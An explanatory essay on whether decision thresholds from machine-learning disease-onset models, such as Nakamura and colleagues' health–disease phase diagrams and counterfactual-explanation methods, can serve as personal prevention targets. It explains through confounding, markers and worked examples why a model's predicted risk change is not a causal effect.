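# Can thresholds from a disease-prediction model serve as personal goals for prevention?

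## What a risk model predicts and what a prevention goal claims

A clinical prediction model uses information such as a person's age, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will develop it. Doctors use these models to decide who should get a preventive drug or a further test. Some researchers now also search for the measurements at which a model's prediction changes from "will develop the disease" to "will not", and propose those values as targets for the person. Nakamura, Uchino and colleagues (2022), in *Individual health-disease phase diagrams for disease prevention based on machine learning*, did this with health checkups of 3,238 people in Japan. They plotted "health–disease phase diagrams", in which a line separates the values that lead to a prediction of disease from those that do not, and concluded that the diagrams can "be used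 as intervention goals for disease prevention".

Suppose a patient without diabetes has a fasting blood sugar of 115 mg/dL. A model estimates a 27% chance of diabetes within three years, and the doctor explains that 115 is on the "onset" side of a threshold at 110. The doctor might mean that people with such readings often develop diabetes. Counting cases in past health records can test this. Or the doctor might mean that this patient would stay healthy if the reading fell below 110. Counting cases alone can't settle that, because it depends on the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet.

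### From a probability to a boundary

An onset model estimates P(Y=1 | X=x), the probability that a person now free of a disease will develop it within a set period (Y=1), given that the person's measurements X have the values x. For this patient, x includes the reading of 115 and the values of the model's other inputs, and the estimate is 0.27.

To turn the estimate into a yes or no, someone has to pick a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which the output counts as "will develop the disease". Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should be made on medical grounds, not statistical ones, because a threshold sets how many unnecessary interventions doctors will accept for each useful one. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an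 ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, doctors accept that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for every woman who has it for a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

The decision boundary is the set of input values at which the predicted probability equals the threshold. If the patient's clinic uses a threshold of 20%, and the model predicts 20% at a blood sugar of 110 with the patient's other measurements unchanged, the boundary is at 110. A clinic that wanted to catch more cases might use 10%, and the same model might then put the boundary at 100 for the same patient. A target based on the boundary may look like a fact of physiology, but it depends partly on how many false alarms the clinic accepts.

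Nakamura and colleagues chose thresholds by the F1 score rather than by medical costs. F1 combines the share of actual cases a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures by two criteria: whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

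Risk changes very little right at the threshold. Even if lowering blood sugar reduced risk as much as the model's curve suggests, a patient who went from 115 to 109 would lower their risk from 27% to about 19%, which is still far from a guarantee of staying healthy.

Once the follow-up period is over, each prediction falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Disease develops | Disease does not develop |
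|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts onset** | True positive | False positive |
| **Model predicts no onset** | False negative | True negative |

Nakamura and colleagues call the false positives "prevented onset" records. A false positive is only a case where the model predicted disease that did not occur, but their term also implies that something prevented the disease.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often disease occurs, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk fall ill. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham were almost equally good at ranking people by risk, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At a threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74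 for intervention, while QRISK2-2011 selected 110. A personal threshold taken from a poorly calibrated model would also be in the wrong place. But even a well-calibrated model only predicts how often disease occurs among people who happen to have a given value. Its prediction may not hold for people who have just moved to that value from a higher one.

### Observing a value and setting it

Statisticians express the doctor's claim about lowering the reading with potential outcomes. Let Y(115) stand for whether the patient gets diabetes if their blood sugar stays at 115, and Y(105) for whether they get it if something brings their blood sugar down to 105. Nobody can observe both, because the patient lives through only one. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) lists four kinds of people. Applied to blood sugar, some would get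 diabetes at either value ("doomed"), some at neither ("immune"), some only at the higher value, and a few perhaps only at the lower one. The goal helps people who would get diabetes only at the higher value. A patient who reaches 105 and stays healthy may be one of them or may be immune, and the outcome doesn't show which.

A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to the same people under one action and under another, so a causal claim has to make both actions explicit. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* points out that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. The goal "get below 110" likewise has an effect only relative to an alternative, such as staying at 115 or drifting up to 125.

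Because nobody can measure the effect in a single person, researchers estimate averages over groups. Sheehan and Didelez (2019), in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, write P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) for the probability of disease when an intervention sets X to x. In potential-outcomes notation, this is P(Y(x)=1). It can differ from P(Y=1 | X=x), the probability of disease among people who already have X=x. They give the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because smokers tend to have them, so P(Y=1 | X=stained) is higher than P(Y=1 | X=clean). Scrubbing off the stains does not affect the lungs, so P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) is the same for stained and clean fingers.

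For people like the patient, with the same other measurements, the benefit that the goal promises is

P(Y=1 | do(X=115)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=105)).

The model supplies

P(Y=1 | X=115) − P(Y=1 | X=105),

which might be 27% minus 14%, or 13 percentage points. Anyone who reads the boundary as a goal is taking those 13 points for the effect. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, treat it as well known that standard risk models do not estimate such effects. A standard model cannot tell a patient "what is my risk if I take statins" as distinct from "what is my risk if I make no changes".

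One reason for the gap is confounding. For a prevention goal, a confounder is something that influences both whether a person's measurements improve and whether the disease develops. Confounding can even reverse the sign of an association. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the primary-care records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes drugs to lower it, the model gives a risk of 11%. If the entry for the drugs is changed to "no", the predicted risk drops to 8%, but that is not a reason for her to stop taking them. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, had probably led doctors to prescribe the drugs and had also raised the risk. Sperrin and colleagues describe it as common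 for predictive models to give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect.

### Causes, markers and early effects

Whether lowering a measurement helps depends on how the measurement is connected to the disease. Blood pressure is a cause of cardiovascular disease. In the causal diagram that Sperrin and colleagues use, antihypertensive drugs affect the disease by lowering systolic pressure.

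Urate, the substance behind gout, seems to be a marker for chronic kidney disease, meaning that it is associated with the disease but doesn't cause it. According to *The pathophysiology of hyperuricaemia and its possible relationship to cardiovascular disease*, most studies find that people with higher urate more often develop kidney disease later, independently of other risk factors, and animal experiments suggest that urate does harm. But kidney disease can also raise urate, which makes the human data hard to interpret. In *No causal effects of serum urate levels*, Jordan, Choi and colleagues (2019) used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited gene variants as a natural stand-in for random assignment, and found no causal effect of urate on kidney disease. A model that predicts the onset of kidney disease could still make good use of urate, and one could still set a threshold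 on it, even if urate doesn't cause the disease.

An input's predictive strength is a poor guide to whether it causes the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, showed this in a simulated hospital population whose causes of disease they had set themselves. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients with XGBoost, the algorithm that Nakamura and colleagues also used. On 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and ranked a patient with kidney disease above one without in about 80% of pairs. Its strongest predictor was an insulin prescription, which had no effect on the kidneys. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the kidney disease, and the researchers had left diabetes out of the model. A patient who took this predictor as advice would stop taking insulin. Smoking, which did cause kidney disease in the simulation, was the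 weakest predictor because hypertension already provided most of the same information.

A measurement can also be an early effect of the disease. *Select Endocrine Disorders and Exosomes in Early PDAC Diagnosis* summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues that compared the fasting blood sugar of 219 people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer with that of similar people without cancer. The groups did not differ three years before the diagnosis, but over the next six months the future patients' blood sugar rose above normal. Among people whose tumours were surgically removed, those with larger tumours had higher blood sugar. Lowering that blood sugar would not remove the tumour. *Diabetes and Pancreatic Cancer* describes a "dual causality" in which diabetes that has lasted more than three years is a recognised risk factor for the cancer, while diabetes that appears in the two or three years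 before the cancer is diagnosed may be caused by it. The risk of pancreatic cancer is four to seven times the usual in the first two years after a diabetes diagnosis, and one and a half to two times the usual after the fourth year.

The patient with a reading of 115 is a harder case than any of these. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly by blood sugar, so a raised reading may reflect an early stage of the disease the model predicts.

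### Choosing whom to treat and telling a person what value to reach

Doctors use most medical thresholds to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) states the rule formally. Given a model f and a threshold λ, a doctor treats a person with measurements x if and only if f(x) > λ. British primary-care doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, in roughly this way to decide who should start statins.

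The inputs to this rule do not have to be causes, so stained fingers would be a good input. Suppose statins cut everyone's risk by a quarter. Risk then falls by five percentage points for a person at 20% and by one point for a person at 4%. It therefore makes sense to offer statins to the person at 20%, even if much of that risk comes from age, which nobody can lower.

The rule does need evidence that the treatment works for the people whom the threshold selects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that the best decisions apply a threshold to the causal effect of the intervention, which is not the same as baseline risk. The two can differ greatly. van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing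 tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

Low predicted risks can also mislead. In a model of pneumonia deaths that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, patients with asthma had low predicted risks because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that protected them. To test whether a rule helps patients, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns some groups of clinicians to have access to the model. They also describe a check that needs no new trial, which uses an existing trial of the treatment and looks at the patients whose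 randomly assigned treatment matched the rule.

When a doctor gives a person a value to reach, the change in that value is itself the treatment. A statin trial can support a rule about who gets statins, but it isn't evidence for a blood sugar goal of 110. Without other evidence, the only estimate of the goal's benefit is the drop in the model's predicted risk as the input changes, and that drop is an effect only if the input's relation to the disease is causal. If blood sugar were related to diabetes as stained fingers are to lung cancer, a treatment rule based on it could still identify the right people, but reaching the goal would not itself prevent diabetes. A diet might lower both such a marker and the risk, but the benefit would then come from the diet, and there would be no particular reason to aim for the threshold value.

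Sperrin and colleagues want to tell people what their cardiovascular risk would be at a healthy weight or blood pressure. They set each modifiable risk factor's contribution to an estimate of its causal effect instead of using the value an ordinary model would fit, and they have to assume a diagram of which factors act on which. Nakamura and colleagues kept their model as fitted to the data, then looked for support in the later records of people for whom it had predicted disease. They add that prospective studies are still needed, in which people act on their personal boundaries and researchers follow the outcomes.

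## How a personal boundary is computed from an onset model

Nakamura and colleagues (*Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, 2023) used data from the Iwaki Health Promotion Project, a yearly checkup for residents of one district of Hirosaki City in northern Japan. The 3,238 adults in the study had 13,922 checkups between 2005 and 2018, about four each. The checkups covered more than 3,000 items, including blood tests, body fat and lifestyle, and the project also had genetic data.

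### From checkup records to a threshold

Nakamura and colleagues built an onset model for each of 11 chronic conditions, including diabetes, chronic kidney disease, hypertension, dementia and obesity. They defined most of these by checkup readings. For example, they defined diabetes as a fasting blood sugar of at least 126 mg/dL, an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects blood sugar over a longer period) of at least 6.5%, or treatment for diabetes. For each model, they took records of people who did not yet have the disease and marked a record as positive if the person met the definition at any checkup in the next three years.

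Some models predict a reading largely from an earlier value of the same reading. The most important input to the obesity model was body mass index (BMI), and obesity was defined as a BMI of 25 or more. The most important inputs to the diabetes model were HbA1c and blood sugar, which also determine the diagnosis.

The researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the participants and tested them on the other 20%. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. They dropped the least useful inputs step by step until each model had 25.

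The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the models rank people by risk. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen record that led to the disease than to one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.919 for diabetes and 0.871 for chronic kidney disease. The weakest model, for a loss of mobility called locomotive syndrome, had an AUC of 0.656.

For each model, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 score:

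F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The diabetes test data had 24, 38 and 26 of these, so F1 was 48/112, or 0.43. The formula does not use the 1,521 true negatives. The researchers split the training participants into five groups, found the best threshold for each group in turn, and used the median of the five, which was 0.132 for diabetes and 0.070 for chronic kidney disease.

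Such low thresholds are unsurprising for diseases that few people develop within three years, but they affect what a goal means. By the model's estimate, a person just over the diabetes threshold of 0.132 has an 87% chance of not getting diabetes in that time. With this threshold, the patient in the earlier example would still be above it at a blood sugar of 105, where the predicted risk was 14%.

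### Varying one input

With 25 inputs, the decision boundary has too many dimensions to draw. One way to explore it is to vary one input in a single person's record, hold the rest fixed, and record the prediction at each value. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named the resulting curve an individual conditional expectation, or ICE, in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. If x_S is the input that varies and x_C stands for all the others, the curve plots f(x_S, x_C) against x_S, with x_C fixed at that person's values. The patient's predicted risks at blood sugars of 115, 110 and 105 are three points on such a curve. An XGBoost model's curve has steps because its output changes only at values where one of its trees splits, so the curve can cross the threshold only at those values.

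Goldstein and colleagues proposed these curves because an average can hide differences between people. They fitted a model to the records of 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had diabetes. On average, the predicted risk rose with skin thickness at the back of the upper arm, a sign of obesity. The individual curves were nearly flat for many people but rose steeply for others.

The curves also show a weakness of the procedure. A model returns a number for any combination of inputs, including ones that never occur. In one simulation, Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which two inputs were never both positive. The model's predictions still rose steadily in the region with no data. Similarly, if the procedure lowers the patient's blood sugar to 80 but leaves HbA1c at the level that went with 115, the new record may not resemble anyone in the training data.

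An ICE curve describes the fitted model. Goldstein and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the curve's patterns also hold in the process that produced the data.

### Varying two inputs and adjusting the rest

Nakamura and colleagues extended ICE to two inputs and added a correction for unrealistic combinations. They call the method p-mICE, for projected-multivariate individual conditional expectation.

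Step 1 changes the two axis variables, which the researchers call "intervention variables" even though their values change only in the calculation. For each variable, the researchers take the range of values in the training data, excluding the top and bottom 0.5%. They then move the person's value up and down in steps of 4% of that range, to a maximum of 40% in either direction. If blood sugar ranged from 70 to 170 mg/dL, for example, each step would be 4 mg/dL, and the diagram for a patient at 115 would run from 75 to 155. Each axis has up to 21 values, so a diagram has up to 441 points. Since 25 inputs form 300 pairs, one checkup can produce up to 300 diagrams.

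Step 2 adjusts the other 23 inputs at each of these points. The algorithm finds the records most similar to the altered one in the training data and the person's own record. It uses six of them for diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and between four and eight for the other diseases. It then replaces each of the 23 inputs with an average of the values in these records, giving more weight to closer records. The model uses the adjusted record to classify each point as onset or non-onset, and the personal boundary runs between the two groups.

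A small diagram can be worked out by hand. Suppose the patient has a blood sugar of 115 mg/dL, triglycerides (a type of blood fat) of 200 mg/dL and a waist of 96 cm, and that an invented model uses only these three inputs. The risk is 27% now, and would be 20% at a blood sugar of 110 and 14% at 105. Every 40 mg/dL off the triglycerides takes away four percentage points, and every centimetre off the waist takes away half a point. The threshold is 20%. Each cell of the diagram gives the risk after step 1, followed by the risk after step 2:

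| | Triglycerides 200 | Triglycerides 160 | Triglycerides 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blood sugar 115** | 27% → 27% | 23% → 22.5% | 19% → 18% |
| **Blood sugar 110** | 20% → 19% | 16% → 14.5% | 12% → 10% |
| **Blood sugar 105** | 14% → 12% | 10% → 7.5% | 6% → 3% |

In step 1 the waist stays at 96 cm, and three points are at or above 20%. If triglycerides stay at 200, the patient has to get down to 105 to reach a non-onset point.

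For step 2, suppose the two records most similar to the point with a blood sugar of 110 and triglycerides of 200 belong to people with waists of 95 and 91 cm, and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The new waist is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 91 = 94 cm. This is 2 cm less than the patient's waist, so the risk drops by one percentage point to 19%, and the point moves to the non-onset side. In the other cells, the assumed new waists are between 90 and 96 cm.

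After step 2, a blood sugar of 110 is enough for somebody with a waist of 94 cm, but the diagram's axes show only blood sugar and triglycerides. If the patient reached 110 but still had a waist of 96 cm, the same model would put the risk at 20% and predict onset. With the real models, a goal for two measurements can depend on changes in 23 others that the diagram doesn't show. These can include things nobody can change, such as age, which contributed to many of the models. Step 2 replaces age like any other input, so a point on the diagram may represent somebody a little younger than the patient.

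### What the boundaries looked like

The boundaries differed a lot between people. For chronic kidney disease, the researchers plotted blood sugar against the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys work. An eGFR below 60 is the usual criterion for the disease. Depending on a person's other measurements, the model predicted onset only when eGFR was already close to 60 for some people, and at clearly higher values for others. In the hypertension diagrams, a person with stiffened arteries could be on the onset side of the boundary even without high blood pressure.

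Most diagrams had no boundary because every point had the same prediction. This was true of 91.5% of the diagrams for diabetes. The model predicted onset for only 62 of the 1,609 diabetes test records, so many of these diagrams probably belong to healthy people who would stay below the threshold anywhere in the plotted range.

For people with a prediction of onset, the researchers also counted how often no plotted change would reverse it:

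| Disease | Diagrams without a boundary | Onset predictions that no single input could reverse | Onset predictions that no pair of inputs could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 91.5% | 4 of 62 | 0 of 62 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 85.1% | 0 of 103 | 0 of 103 |
| Hypertension | 69.9% | 73 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | 51.9% | 61 of 145 | 7 of 145 |

So almost everyone with a prediction of onset could get a goal of some kind. This coverage is less impressive given that each person had up to 300 pairs of inputs and needed only one successful pair. The successful pair might also be of little use to a patient. For example, one of the diagrams for kidney disease has immunoglobulin A, an antibody, on one axis. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that high levels may reflect IgA nephropathy, a common cause of chronic kidney disease. In that case, the antibody level is a sign of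 a disease that needs its own diagnosis.

Boundaries also moved from year to year. The researchers followed one participant's diagrams for diabetes, with triglycerides and waist on the axes. In the first year, the model predicted onset, and the boundary depended mainly on triglycerides. The onset region later disappeared, but it was back three years after the first diagram, and the participant would then have needed large reductions in both measurements to leave it. A year later, the participant met the definition of diabetes. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the target values change, so a patient would need a new diagram after every checkup.

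Some boundaries contradicted medical knowledge. In one randomly selected person's diagram for kidney disease, total cholesterol had the opposite effect on the prediction from what doctors would expect, so following the diagram would have meant raising cholesterol. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up individual differences that nobody had described.

Medication probably explains a similar pattern in Canadian data. *Counterfactual-based Recommendations for Prevention of High-Prevalence Chronic Diseases* (Lenatti, 2026) studied 6,329 people with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range. Some of the computed advice was to raise LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower. People who went on to develop diabetes had slightly lower LDL than those who returned to normal blood sugar (a median of 2.89 against 3.05 mmol/L), but more of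 them were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs (44% against 33%). The model probably linked lower LDL to diabetes because of these drugs. Medication may explain less of the Iwaki result, because only 4.9% of the men and 7.0% of the women there were taking drugs for high blood fats at their first checkup.

### A check against people's later records

Step 2 assumes that when a person's blood sugar falls, their other measurements come to resemble those of people who already have lower blood sugar. Nakamura and colleagues could test this because the Iwaki participants came back year after year.

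The researchers took people with a prediction of onset and looked up their two axis variables at a later checkup. They then guessed each person's other measurements at that checkup in two ways. The first guess kept the old values, as in step 1, and the second used the weighted average from step 2. After putting all measurements on a common scale, they calculated how far each guess was from the person's actual record at that checkup.

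The step 2 guess was closer to the truth on average for all 11 diseases, and the difference was statistically significant for all but dementia, which had only five predictions of onset in the test data. For diabetes, step 2 reduced the distance by 0.062 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The standard deviation was larger than the mean for every disease except knee osteoarthritis, so step 2 probably moved many records further from the truth. Nakamura and colleagues report the reduction but not the remaining distance, so it is hard to tell how realistic the adjusted records are.

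The researchers had also optimised the method for the task on which they tested it. They chose the number of similar records that brought step 2 closest to the training participants' later records. The test participants were different people, so the result is not just overfitting. During tuning, step 2 did worse than leaving the measurements alone for 10 of the 11 diseases when it used a single similar record instead of several. The gain came from averaging, which pulls unusual values towards typical ones. People's unusual readings also tend to be less unusual at the next checkup, so part of the improvement may have little to do with how measurements change together.

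The check supports the modest claim that p-mICE simulates more plausible combinations of measurements than changing two inputs alone. It provides no evidence on whether changing those measurements prevents a disease, because the distances would be the same whether or not the people later fell ill.

### Other ways to compute a goal

With a phase diagram, the patient and doctor choose a point on the non-onset side. Other researchers have a computer choose the point by searching for the smallest change in a person's inputs that changes the predicted class. This is called a counterfactual explanation. *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactual explanations to set goals for preventing type 2 diabetes.

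The researchers used Canadian primary-care records from 2,791 patients who later developed type 2 diabetes, the "high-risk" class, and 2,791 who did not, the "low-risk" class. The classifier had ten inputs, including blood sugar, blood pressure, BMI and blood fats. The researchers averaged each patient's readings from a period that ended a year before the diagnosis or, for patients without diabetes, a year before the last visit. The classifier draws one region around each class instead of estimating a probability. It makes the regions as small as it can while enclosing as many of the right patients as possible, and it leaves patients unclassified if they don't clearly belong to either region. It put 59% of the test patients in the correct region.

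To find a goal, the algorithm spreads 10,000 points over the low-risk region and picks the one closest to the patient. It keeps age, sex and any existing hypertension diagnosis fixed. The closest point is nearly always at the edge of the region, where a small fluctuation would put the patient back at high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore made a second, smaller low-risk region meant to include fewer than 8% of the high-risk patients.

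The choice of region depended on how cautious the researchers wanted to be, and it made a large difference to the goals. One 63-year-old woman had a fasting blood sugar of 6.2 mmol/L (about 112 mg/dL) and a systolic blood pressure of 133. Her goals were 5.3 mmol/L (95 mg/dL) and 124 with the original region, and 4.5 mmol/L (81 mg/dL) and 114 with the smaller one.

Lenatti and colleagues judged the goals partly by computed measures. With the smaller region, the algorithm found a goal for 65% of the patients. All of these goals were in the low-risk class because the algorithm searches only inside that class. The average change was 12% of the largest possible change, so the goals were close to the patients' current values. These measures do not show whether reaching the goals prevents disease.

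The researchers also surveyed seven clinicians, who all agreed with the stricter goals for the 63-year-old woman. Those goals included lowering her HDL, the "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, even though the guideline value for women is above 1.3. Three clinicians disagreed with the goals for a 55-year-old man, whose BMI was to fall from 44.1 to 40. The main concern was that losing so little weight would not reduce his risk. When the clinicians were asked to judge risk themselves, four rated an 84-year-old woman's risk as minor, and she developed diabetes within a year. Clinicians can catch some absurd goals, but here they missed one, and their agreement does not measure whether a goal benefits the patient.

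Later work has tried to make such goals more realistic. In her 2026 thesis, Lenatti describes a computed goal for a patient at high cardiovascular risk in which systolic blood pressure falls from 138 to 97 while BMI rises from 32.1 to 37.7. She developed a statistical filter that rejects goals like this.

She also compared ordinary counterfactual explanations with a version that follows a diagram of which measurements affect which others, using 56 people with prediabetes for whom the model predicted diabetes. With one search method and clinical limits on the values, the ordinary version required an average drop in BMI of 9.5, or about 27 kg for a person 1.7 m tall, and a drop in blood sugar of 0.61 mmol/L. The version with the causal diagram required a larger drop in BMI, 12.2, and a slight rise in blood sugar. In two thirds of the cases it also changed whether the person had chronic obstructive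 pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease. Both versions used the same people and the same model, so much of what a patient would be told depended on the search procedure.

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) also searches for the smallest change that reverses a prediction, but it uses no causal model because building one is too difficult.

Tools already in use tend to predict disease without setting personal targets. Oyama, Seto and Yamamoto at Osaka University developed a model with checkup data from Osaka's public health insurance, which covers 600,000 checkups a year. The mobile app Asmile now uses it to show users their probability of developing diabetes, hypertension or abnormal blood fats within three years. The developers hope this will encourage people to look after their health, but they do not describe any personal target values. Oh, Kim and colleagues in South Korea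 likewise set out to predict hypertension and diabetes from routine screening, as a basis for personal prevention (*Development of a Personal Health Management Service Using Clinical Data Warehouse Data*).

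## When changing an input changes the disease and when it changes only the prediction

All the methods described so far find a goal by changing a model's inputs until the prediction changes. If a patient makes the same change in real life, their risk of disease may fall by as much as the predicted risk, by more, by less, or not at all. Two examples with invented numbers show why.

### Lowering a marker

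In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people without a disease, 200 have a process under way that no checkup detects, such as slow inflammation. The process raises a biomarker and causes the disease, but the biomarker itself has no effect on the disease. The biomarker is high in 80% of the people with the process and 20% of the others. Within three years, 50% of the people with the process and 5% of the others develop the disease, whatever their biomarker value.

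| | People | People who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Process, high value** | 160 | 80 |
| **Process, low value** | 40 | 20 |
| **No process, high value** | 160 | 8 |
| **No process, low value** | 640 | 32 |

Suppose the biomarker is a model's only input. Of the 320 people with a high value, 88 fall ill, so the model assigns them a risk of 88/320, or 27.5%. Of the 680 people with a low value, 52 fall ill, so it assigns them a risk of 52/680, or 7.6%. The model is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 20%, it predicts onset only for people with a high value, so the goal would be a low value.

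Suppose a drug lowers the biomarker in all 320 people with a high value and has no other effect. The model's prediction for each of them drops to 7.6%, which would mean about 24 cases. But 160 of the 320 still have the hidden process, and 80 of those fall ill, along with 8 of the other 160. That makes 88 cases, a risk of 27.5%, the same as without the drug.

Without the drug, a low value is a good sign because it usually means that the process is absent. Only 6% of people whose value was already low have the process (40 of 680), compared with 50% of people whose value the drug lowered. So P(Y=1 | X=low) is 7.6%, but P(Y=1 | do(X=low)) is 27.5% for people who started with a high value. Testing the model on more health records would not reveal the problem, because its predictions are correct for people who haven't taken the drug.

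Changing some inputs of real onset models may change only the prediction, not the disease. Antibody levels ranked high in many of the models that Nakamura and colleagues built. The researchers suggest this may be because antibody levels are linked to lifestyle, metabolic abnormalities and chronic inflammation. If an antibody level only reflects inflammation, lowering it to a personal boundary would not help the patient.

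### Holding an effect fixed

A model can also understate the benefit of a change. Suppose a smaller waist reduces the risk of diabetes both directly and by lowering blood glucose. A simple linear model has waist and glucose as inputs, and it gets both direct effects right: 0.5 percentage points of risk per centimetre and 0.4 points per mg/dL. A patient whose waist shrinks by 5 cm also has a drop in glucose of 4 mg/dL, so their risk falls by

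5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1 points.

An ICE curve for waist holds glucose fixed, so it shows a drop in risk of only 2.5 percentage points and makes the goal too large. If the patient's risk is now 24.1% and the threshold is 20%, the curve reaches the threshold at a loss of 8.2 cm, although 5 cm would be enough.

Holding one input fixed can reverse the direction of another's effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an example with simulated data on parents' income (P), school funding (F) and graduates' starting salaries (S). Apart from random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If income rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises by 1.75, and salaries rise by 1.75 − 0.75 = 1. If funding were held at its old level, the same rise in income would lower salaries by 0.75.

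The rise of 1 is the total effect of income, and the fall of 0.75 is its natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing income while everything else keeps its earlier value. Loftus and colleagues prove that ICE curves and their average over many people, called a partial dependence plot, always show natural direct effects.

These are effects on the model's output, which may not match effects in the world. When they trained a random forest (another model made of many decision trees) on the salary data, its prediction rose with income when funding was held fixed, although the true direct effect of income is negative. To show total effects on a prediction, they add a causal model of the inputs, so that changing income also changes funding.

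A phase diagram with waist and glucose on its axes would avoid the error in the diabetes example, because a patient who lost 5 cm from their waist would move along both axes. But other inputs can cause the same error. For example, a lasting fall in glucose also lowers HbA1c, and a curve that holds HbA1c fixed leaves out this change.

### The back-door condition

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when a partial dependence plot does show a causal effect. Let x_S be the input that varies and x_C the values of all the others. The height of the plot at x_S is the average prediction if everyone in the data had that value but kept their own x_C:

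Σ f(x_S, x_C) P(X_C = x_C), summed over all values of x_C.

They noticed that this has the same form as a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from ordinary records:

P(Y=1 | do(X_S = x_S)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C) P(X_C = x_C).

The two are equal if the model f estimates the probability of disease accurately. But Pearl's formula holds only if the other inputs meet the back-door condition:

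- None of them is an effect of the input that varies, even indirectly.
- Together they block every "back-door path" between that input and the disease. Roughly, this means that they account for everything that influences both.

The waist example breaks the condition because glucose is an effect of waist. The marker example breaks it because the model omits the hidden process, which influences both the biomarker and the disease. If a checkup could detect the process and the model included it, the plot would be correct. The average prediction would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% at both low and high biomarker values, so the plot would be flat.

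Adding an input can introduce a new bias, even when the model needs that input. Suppose weight affects both blood sugar and some disease, so a model must include weight to isolate the effect of blood sugar. Suppose weight also depends on diet, which affects blood sugar, and on smoking, which causes the disease. Smoking keeps weight down, so among people of the same weight, those who eat more are more likely to smoke. In a model with only weight and blood sugar, some of the harm from smoking would show up in the curve for blood sugar. The model would need diet or smoking as an input too.

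Zhao and Hastie applied the plots to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Houses further from the city's employment centres were more expensive on average. But when they varied only distance, holding crime and the other inputs fixed, the predicted price fell as distance increased. They suggest that people prefer to live near the centre, all else being equal, but that central areas have drawbacks such as more crime. Air pollution plausibly met the first part of the condition, because it probably doesn't affect the other inputs. The plots showed little change in price up to a certain level of pollution and then a sharp drop. Even so, they say further work would be needed to find out whether pollution caused the drop.

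The checkup models are much less likely to meet the condition. Nakamura and colleagues chose inputs for their predictive value, so they could have left out a confounder if other inputs carried most of the same information. They also excluded "ambiguous items, such as answers to questionnaires", which probably removed much of what participants had reported about diet, exercise and smoking. These habits affect both a person's measurements and their risk of disease.

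If the condition held, an ICE curve would give the average effect among people who share the patient's other inputs. Checking the condition requires causal knowledge, which Zhao and Hastie say people usually neglect when they collect data for prediction. They recommend using the plots to form causal hypotheses, then testing these with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

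### Why similar records do not simulate an intervention

The second step of p-mICE adjusts the other inputs to match similar records, which may look like a solution. If the patient's waist shrinks in the diagram, the similar records will tend to have lower glucose, and the prediction will reflect that lower glucose.

But these records come from people who already had a smaller waist. They show which other values usually go with a smaller waist, not how this patient's values would change with weight loss. In statistical terms, the step conditions on waist size instead of simulating an action that changes it.

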